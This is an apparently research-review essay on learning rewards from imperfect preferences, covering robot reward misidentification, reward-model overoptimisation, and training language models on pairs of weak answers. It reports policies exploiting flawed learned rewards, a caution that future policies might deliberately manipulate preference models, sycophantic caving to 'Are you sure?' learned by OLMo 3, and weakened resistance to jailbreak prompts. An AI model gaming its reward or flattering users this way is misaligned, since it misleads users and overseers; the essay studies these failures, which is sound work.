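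Other work questions whether a method should pick a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every comparison is correct but T-REX's fitting rule gets the best action wrong. Suppose action A is worth 1 point, B and C are worth nothing, and the learned rewards must be at least zero and add up to 1. Two comparisons favour a policy that takes B 99% of the time and A the rest over a policy that always takes C. A third favours always taking A over always taking C. The best fit gives the whole point to B, because the policy that mostly takes B wins two of the three comparisons. Adding one direct comparison of A with B would give A the highest learned reward. The example relies on the fixed total, which T-REX's neural networks don't have, but it shows that correct but incomplete comparisons can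 mislead a method that learns a single reward.

Kim and colleagues instead keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount. They tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew a different one. Under the reward their method chose, the truly best policy fell short by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by 0.04 with all 20. The shortfall under a standard method barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. Although no demonstrator was good, together they covered everything a good policy needed. The method requires someone to specify how poor each demonstrator is, and the researchers suggest tuning these limits when nobody knows. Other researchers have developed Bayesian versions of T-REX that keep many candidate rewards to estimate how badly a policy might do.

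T-REX and D-REX also leave the reward unchanged while the policy trains. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep updating their scoring model on the policy's new behaviour. They treat every demonstrator as a mixture of the same good policy and the same bad one, in unknown proportions, and use the differences between demonstrators to separate the two. Even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was good, the learned policies did about as well as ones trained on the good part alone. The method had to find good behaviour already in the data rather than extrapolate to it. It needs at least one answer from an expert, because the data can't show which of the two policies is the good one.

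*TROFI* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, using T-REX to learn a reward from a ranked subset of recorded runs and then scoring every state in the full set of recordings. Policies can then learn from the scored recordings instead of exploring wherever the learned reward is highest.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent system, adds successful demonstrations to poor ones. Its reward model learned from more than a million recordings, many of them failures, from 21 types of robot. The model learns from recordings of experts to rate progress from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at its completion. It also learns from comparisons that a program generates, for example by ranking a success above a failure, or a normal video above one that runs partly backwards.

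The researchers tested how well the model's scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. A result of 1 means perfect agreement with the true order, and 0 means none. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. Replacing the underlying pretrained vision-language model with a different network that lacked its pretraining gave only 0.01. The full model, used as a reward on a real robot arm, raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes.

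The comparisons and failures clearly helped here, but the model had to generalise to new robots, scenes and tasks, not to better performance than it had seen. Its progress scale ends when the task is complete, so its training gives it no basis for ranking a faster or neater success above an expert's.

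## Preference models that pass held-out tests and fail when optimised

Brown and colleagues' T-REX policies beat their demonstrations, in the better cases because the learned reward still ranked behaviour correctly beyond the demonstrated range. A later paper that Brown co-authored, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), reports the opposite result. Its preference models were trained on expert behaviour and tens of thousands of correct comparisons, with all the information that the true reward depends on. They did very well on held-out comparisons, but the policies trained on their rewards failed.

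### Three simulated robot tasks

In the first task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. In the second, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and in the third it scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on that reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20 percentage points. This gave them 324 trajectories. They used the true reward to decide which trajectory was better in each of the 52,326 possible pairs.

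A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
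| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward of the first policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward of the second policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the preference model was at fault. If the reinforcement learning algorithm had just failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would still have had the higher learned reward. The comparisons included the expert's own runs, and the failing policies were far worse than those, so the failure was not caused by exceeding the quality range of the comparisons.

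More comparisons helped on the feeding task, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. On the scratching task, the success rate never exceeded about 1%. On the reaching task, increasing the number of pairs from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, one of the robots on which T-REX had worked well. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the good policy than for the policy trained on that reward, so the preference model was roughly right and the failure came from the reinforcement learning. They attribute the model's accuracy to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

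### How the feeding robot ended up behind the patient's head

The reward network for the feeding task received the difference in position between the spoon and the mouth. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. But in most of the data the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving towards the back of the head. The network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, so the policy brought the spoon to the mouth and then continued past it, even behind the head.

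Such a model can pass a test. Suppose 5% of runs end with the spoon behind the mouth, and distances from the mouth follow the same distribution on both sides. A model that always scores the spoon higher the further back it is correctly judges every pair with both spoons in front, about 90% of all pairs. It also gets right half of the 9.5% with one spoon on each side, and none of the 0.25% with both behind. Its accuracy is 95%, but it gives its highest score to a spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

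### What made the confusion worse

In the reaching task, the network's inputs included joint speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. In the training data, high-reward states happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect until a policy learned to fold up the arm and spin it very fast. Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost in proportion to the number of such distractor features they removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

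They then simulated imperfect raters. Raters who followed the Bradley–Terry formula mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The resulting preference model was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but the policy trained on it did far worse. The noise evidently gave no protection here, although in theory it helps to reveal how large differences in reward are. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons.

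Hiding relevant information from the preference model reduced performance the most. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers withheld information about what happened to the food from the preference model, success fell to 4%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the preference model needed this information.

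A preference model can also fail when its inputs contain all the information it needs. A good scratch requires touching the right spot, moving from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network could have worked this out from its inputs, but it did not learn to, even when the researchers used larger networks and more data. Success rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

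Comparing the learned and true rewards directly explains why the tests missed these problems. The researchers used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless differences such as potential shaping but depends on the states over which it is measured. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

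Two obvious remedies failed in preliminary trials. A penalty for leaving the training data made the problem worse, because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too. The researchers also added comparisons of ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the policy's success rate stayed low.

### Choosing better comparisons and asking for reasons

Later work tried to give the preference model evidence that separates the true cause from features that occur with it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds designed to mislead a preference model. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in runs that go straight to the goal, still water predicts success. A preference model may learn to reward still water,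 which an agent can get by standing still anywhere.

Their method picks the run whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then inserts it into a complete ranking of the runs chosen so far. Each insertion takes a few judgements and implies many more comparisons. In the grid world with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7, mainly because fewer training runs learned the wrong goal. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence is modest because each task had only five training runs. The method also depends on having runs to rank that separate the two explanations.

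Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, asked for a reason with each comparison. In their simulated tasks, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and the test swaps the colours. A language model turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the preference model's internal representation of a trajectory. Training then requires the part of the representation along that direction to explain the choice, and the rest to score both trajectories about equally.

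| Accuracy with colours swapped | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons from both tasks, with reasons | 82% | 94% |

All these models scored at least 95% when the colours stayed the same. A model given reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still scored 78% on picking. Models without reasons gained little from extra comparisons, whereas the model with reasons reached 91% on picking when the number of comparisons doubled. This fits Manski's point that a larger sample cannot substitute for a different kind of data. But the benefit was smaller with four tasks, and accuracy on one of them, pulling, fell from 91% to 86%. A program also supplied all the reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. Raters would also have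 to know why they preferred something.

### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

In language models, the same problem usually shows up as overoptimisation. Detecting it requires the true reward of each new policy, which would normally take a great many human judgements to measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the human raters with a preference model of 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the labels. When they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

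Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model. The first term represents the early gain and the second the damage that builds up. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and the gold score there is 1.25. At $d = 5$ all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

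Training without a separate preference model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for methods such as DPO. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with win rates in place of the gold score.

### A writing policy that peaked at 803 and fell to 501

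Many preference models are now language models that read two answers and write a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such models as judges of short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing first ("Thinking"), and others gave only the verdict ("Answer-Only"). In each round of training, the policy wrote two new stories for every prompt, a judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy.

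In one run, the policy and its Thinking judge each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating peaked at 802.8 at step 320 and fell to 501.5 by step 460, while the training judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These are Elo ratings on two separate scales, so only differences within each scale are meaningful. A lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. The later policy's story would therefore beat the earlier one's only about 15% of the time under the gold standard, but about 72% of the time under the training judge.

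This fall was unusually steep. Across eight combinations of policy and judge size, policies trained with Thinking judges lost an average of 130 gold points between their peak and the end of the run, and those trained with Answer-Only judges lost 60. The ratings are also noisy. Another policy in the same comparison gained 128 points in ten steps. Taking the highest of 47 noisy ratings as the peak exaggerates the later drop.

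The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those stories were written by people, and nobody checked how well it agreed with readers about the policy's stories. There is reason to doubt that it would agree as well, because in one setting 94% of the stories from an Answer-Only policy began with the same line when the policy's gold score was at its peak. The fall from 803 to 501 is good evidence that the two preference models diverged under optimisation, but weaker evidence about the quality of the writing.

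The same doubt affects the study's most surprising result. Thinking judges agreed with the gold standard more often on held-out pairs, but Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold score in seven of eight settings. The gold standard was itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, which may have favoured the Answer-Only judges. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, the Answer-Only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. Comparing only Thinking judges avoids part of this problem. One Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy on held-out pairs trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

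### Why average accuracy says little about the answer an optimiser picks

Optimising an imperfect score does not have to reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on how the score's errors relate to the behaviours that optimisation favours. A constant error does no harm, and random error need not cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues show that if the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true reward keeps rising with the score. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of score raises the expected true reward by half a point.

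The true reward falls only if the preference model's errors are worse among the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the preference model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, picking the top-scoring answer works better and better at first, then worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly $n^\star$ answers, where

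$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

One preference model gives right answers a mean score of 2 and wrong answers a mean score of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. It scores the right answer higher in 87% of random pairs, and its turning point is around 3,000 answers. A second model has the same means but a standard deviation of 1.27 for both kinds of answer. Its accuracy is also 87%, but it has no turning point. A test on random pairs cannot distinguish the two models because it rarely includes the one wrong answer in thousands that gets an extreme score.

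*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for policies trained with a KL penalty. Errors in scoring the best answers do far more damage than equally large errors in scoring poor ones, and the damage may not appear until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

Experiments confirm that a preference model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the policy optimised against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten preference models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the optimised policy was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most predictive on test pairs that compared a highly ranked answer with a middling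 one. Testing on answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve predictions, but using more answers per prompt did help, even with the same annotation budget.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate preference model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if it gives nearly the same score to all the policy's current answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its predictions were sometimes still weak.

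### How far larger models and more data delay the decline

Better preference models allow more optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the preference model grew. Halving $\beta$ in the earlier example moves the peak from $d = 2.5$ to $d = 5$ and doubles its height. More comparisons also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

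Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure the benefit of extra comparisons. They trained smaller preference models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

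Their theory gives the same form under a pessimistic premise, that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about unjudged answers. Under this premise, a policy trained with $M$ comparisons can gain at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$ standard deviations of reward, even if every judged answer suits every prompt. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. The agreement in form does not confirm the premise, because real preference models do generalise and these were tested on new prompts. For the smallest preference models, a plain logarithm also fitted almost as well.

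In the story-writing experiments, larger judges mostly raised the peak gold rating. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 when trained with an Answer-Only judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with one of 8 billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. All three peaks came near the end of the recorded training, so the runs show little about how long a larger judge delays the decline. Among Thinking judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

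The evidence is mixed on whether larger policies peak earlier. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But when Raychev and colleagues used a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and one twice as large peaked around step 130, though at a higher rating. With an Answer-Only judge of the same size, the larger policy was still near its best at step 450. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might stop holding once policies could deliberately manipulate the preference model, which they thought the systems of 2022 could not do.

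## Language models trained on pairs of weak answers

Several studies have trained a language model on pairs in which both answers came from weaker models, and the model improved. This may be surprising, given how badly preference models can fail under optimisation.

These results show that comparisons between weak answers can improve a stronger model, but not that a preference model trained on those comparisons would correctly rank answers better than all the weak ones. A small update in roughly the right direction can be enough to improve a model, while ranking much better answers requires scores that remain accurate far outside the range of the training data.

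### An 8B model that learned from a 3B and a 1.5B model

The best-known experiment is by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a version of Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters (8B), that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. For the preference training, Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from many strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to rate them.

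Geng and colleagues replaced all this with two small models from the same family. Both models answered each prompt, and the larger model's answer automatically counted as the better one. The researchers then used DPO to train the 8B model, the student, on up to 265,000 of these pairs. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 are families of open models.

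| Training pairs | Average of the model whose answers were preferred | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Various, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the expensive ones. Their average score of 63.4 was 0.4 points higher, but that lead means little because it comes from the best of five training runs (Tülu 3's score also comes from its best run). The method also raised a second student, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original pairs raised it to 54.8. Treating the larger model's answer as the better one is crude, but GPT-4o chose the same answer in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's choices gave a similar average of 62.9.

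Despite its low average, the smaller 1.5B model scored 41.6 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the student started at 31.2. The student's rise to 39.9 on MATH accounts for about two fifths of its net gain from the weakest pairs, but it only approached the level of the preferred answers. The results on GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems, are better evidence because the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8 even though the preferred answers came from a model that scored 66.2.

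Training a model to imitate weak answers can make it worse, even when training it on comparisons between those answers improves it. In an earlier experiment, Geng and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and kept only answers from models clearly weaker than the ones being trained. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Its average fell to 56.1 after it was trained to imitate the preferred answers, but rose to 64.5 when it was instead trained to prefer them to the rejected ones.

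### Reversed labels and pairs of strong answers

The gain might have come from preference training itself, regardless of the labels. To test this, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired its answers with those of a 3B model from the same family. With these pairs, no preferred answer could be better than what the student already produced.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average on eight benchmarks |
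|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| Preferring its own answers to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| Preferring the 3B model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

The direction of the preference therefore matters, although the differences are all small. Geng and colleagues did not repeat the reversal on the Tülu student, so we don't know how much of its six-point gain depended on the direction of the labels.

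They also trained the Tülu student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student generally gained more when the gap between the two models' ratings was larger, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points.

Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or the 14B model made it worse, although both answers in each pair were usually better than its own. DPO trains the student only to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and in these runs both probabilities fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid good answers. They leave open what makes a difference between two answers useful, apart from how large it is.

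### Three headings over two

Another experiment used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. When Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with these headings, it wrote 5.9 per answer on average. They then trained it on answers with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
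| Imitating answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

After seeing only answers with two or three headings, the model went from writing 6 headings to writing 81. That is a success if more headings are always better, but in one printed example the trained model made almost every word a separate heading, which no reader would want. A rater who likes three headings best would prefer three to two, and so would a rater who likes six best. The pairs therefore showed that more headings were better within that range, but not how many would be too many, just as the comparisons of slow robots could not reveal where extra speed began to do harm.

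In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. They tried several learning rates, penalty weights and amounts of data, and kept the settings that scored best. Training on only part of the data usually worked slightly better than training on all of it. Developers without an answer key would have to guess when to stop.

### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

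Geng and colleagues prove that a student can learn from two teachers worse than itself in a much simpler setting, where models only answer yes or no. Each question is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a bell curve. A model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space that answers yes to every question on its side of the origin, and the correct answers are those given by a "true" direction. A model's alignment $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so an alignment of 0 gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, and an alignment of 1 gives 100%.

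Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, the student therefore moves along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The component of this difference towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c$ is the better teacher's alignment and $\alpha_r$ is the worse teacher's. This is positive however poor both teachers are.

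The rest of the difference is error. Scale all three models' directions to length 1, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the student's, the better teacher's and the worse teacher's directions that lie at right angles to the truth. A student with alignment $\alpha_0$ begins to improve exactly when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r).$$

The dot product on the right measures the overlap between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. If the overlap is large, training strengthens mistakes the student already makes.

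Suppose the teachers have alignments of 0.3 and 0.1, so they are right 60% and 53% of the time, and the student has an alignment of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the overlap must stay below $0.072/0.8 = 0.09$. This limit is lower for better students, falling to about 0.02 for a student with an alignment of 0.95, which is right 90% of the time.

Geng and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to meet because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student with 80% accuracy.

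The guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training. In the example with teachers at 0.3 and 0.1, if all three models' errors are unrelated, the student can gain at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Training for twice the best length removes the gain, and training indefinitely lowers the student's accuracy to about 55%. The theorem therefore shows that weak teachers can move the student in the right direction, but with unrelated errors the effect is far too small to explain a gain of six points.

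If the two teachers instead make the same mistakes, their errors almost cancel in the difference, and they could bring the student to about 94% accuracy. This may be one reason why pairs from a single model family work well, though the experiments on language models don't test it.

### Errors that all the models share

The proof that most pairs of teachers work assumes that the teachers' errors are drawn at random. Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably correlated. Under the condition, an error that both teachers share equally cancels out, so the pairs neither spread it nor correct it. For example, if both models repeat the same popular misconception, no pair will show that an answer without it is better.

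The pairs can make the student worse if the better teacher has more of a shared error than the worse teacher does. Suppose the component along one such error is 0.5 for the student's direction, 0.4 for the better teacher's and 0.2 for the worse teacher's. This error alone adds $0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.1$ to the overlap. This exceeds the limit of 0.09, so the student gets worse from the start unless other errors offset it.

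Something similar seems to have happened with OLMo 3, a released model. Its developers used Geng and colleagues' method for 125,000 of their training pairs, preferring a 32B Qwen model's answers to a 0.6B model's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the 7B version of OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected with a question such as "Are you sure?". Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. The 32B Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model, and OLMo 3 evidently learned this difference along with the useful ones. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

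Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the full training set consisted of conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found no examples of the behaviour in it. As rated by a language model, the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not solve the problem. The teachers' behaviour predicted the problem much better. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Developers could therefore have predicted the problem by testing both teachers first, but only if they had thought to test for that trait.

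The safety results in Geng and colleagues' paper fit this pattern only partly. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the 3B Qwen model resisted less often than the 1.5B one (57.6% against 71.1%), and the resistance rate of the student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. But the rate also fell, to 82.0%, for a student trained on Llama pairs, where the preferred model was the more resistant one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which were the same in both cases, caused part of the decline.

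### Replications in 2026

Two later studies found that pairs of weak answers also help with reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8B reasoning model on mathematics problems, with a 7B model's solutions preferred to a 3B model's. Nobody checked whether the solutions were correct. The 8B model improved about as much as it did when trained on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, in which a correct solution was always preferred to an incorrect one. Training the 8B model to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

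In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on pairs of answers from three families of weaker models. They trained a separate small set of added weights on each family's pairs and merged the three sets. Qwen3 8B gained 6.8 points on average across four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 4.7 from the best single family. Training on all the pairs together did worse than using the best family alone, and training on one family after another left the model worse than it began. Merging may help because each family's pairs contain their own misleading differences, which partly average out, but the researchers attribute the gain to the different skills that the families contribute.

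Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained several small models on the same prompts with two kinds of pairs. In one set, many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them. In the other, the preferred answer always came from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family. The judged pairs raised a 1B OLMo 2 model's average from 38.8 to 43.6, while the single-family pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

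They attribute the failure to habits of style. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then a rule that looks only at this feature picks the preferred answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, preferring bullet points is right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't make this rule less accurate. In one set of pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one 82% of the time. In another, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish the two models' answers to arithmetic problems by formatting alone. The same confusion led the feeding robot to push its spoon past the patient's mouth, and it could explain why students trained on single-family pairs learned to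 predict the labels much better without becoming more capable.

When the answers came from nine models, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of four students, but the gains remained well below those from the judged pairs. Most of the preferred answers came from models larger or newer than the students, so Curci and colleagues did not test weak pairs in the strict sense. Their results do show that a gap in quality between two models is not enough to make pairs of their answers useful. It is unclear why Geng and colleagues matched the results of the original data on a 7B OLMo 2 model when Curci and colleagues fell so far short of them on the 1B version.

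### Preference models trained on a weaker model's labels

All of these experiments measure how good the trained student is. They don't test whether a preference model ranks new answers correctly.

One line of work that does so began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). To imitate people supervising systems more capable than themselves, they trained each strong model on labels from a single weaker one and tested whether it could outperform the weaker model. Geng and colleagues' method instead uses two weak models, which supply answers rather than labels.

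Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied this idea to preference models and tested them on unfamiliar datasets. They trained a 1B model on half of a dataset, using its original labels, and had it label the other half. An 8B model then learned only from the small model's labels. The table shows how often each preference model picked the better answer after training on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness. The other two datasets also concern helpfulness, but with different prompts, answers and raters.

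| Preference model | HelpSteer3, held out | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B, the 1B model's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| 8B, the 1B model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| 8B, original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

The student beat its teacher on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. Across all the transfers tested, the student's accuracy was 6.4 points below that of an 8B model trained directly on the new dataset. Most of that gap came from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels, since the change would have lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels. Students did not always beat their teachers. With Qwen models, the student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 72.7% on held-out pairs, while its teacher scored 75.7%.

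Le and colleagues' remedy is anchoring, which penalises the student when its internal representations drift from those it had before preference training. Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, of which only 0.2 came from the weak labels.

Ranking pairs was again easier than finding the best answer. Without anchoring, the student trained on HelpSteer3 ordered about 70% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but found the best of four answers 45% of the time. With anchoring, it found the best answer 49% of the time.

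This study tests rankings directly, but the new datasets differ from the training data in prompts, writing style and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues did not select the new answers to be better than the training answers. The results therefore apply to unfamiliar kinds of comparison and do not show whether preference models can rank answers above the quality range of their training data.

### Whether DPO's own scores carry over to new answers

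If training on weak pairs taught a DPO student to recognise excellent answers, its implicit scores should rank those answers correctly. The studies of weak pairs did not test this, but there is older evidence on how well such scores generalise.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's scores with those of separate preference models trained on the same data. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was more accurate over 90% of the time. DPO's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

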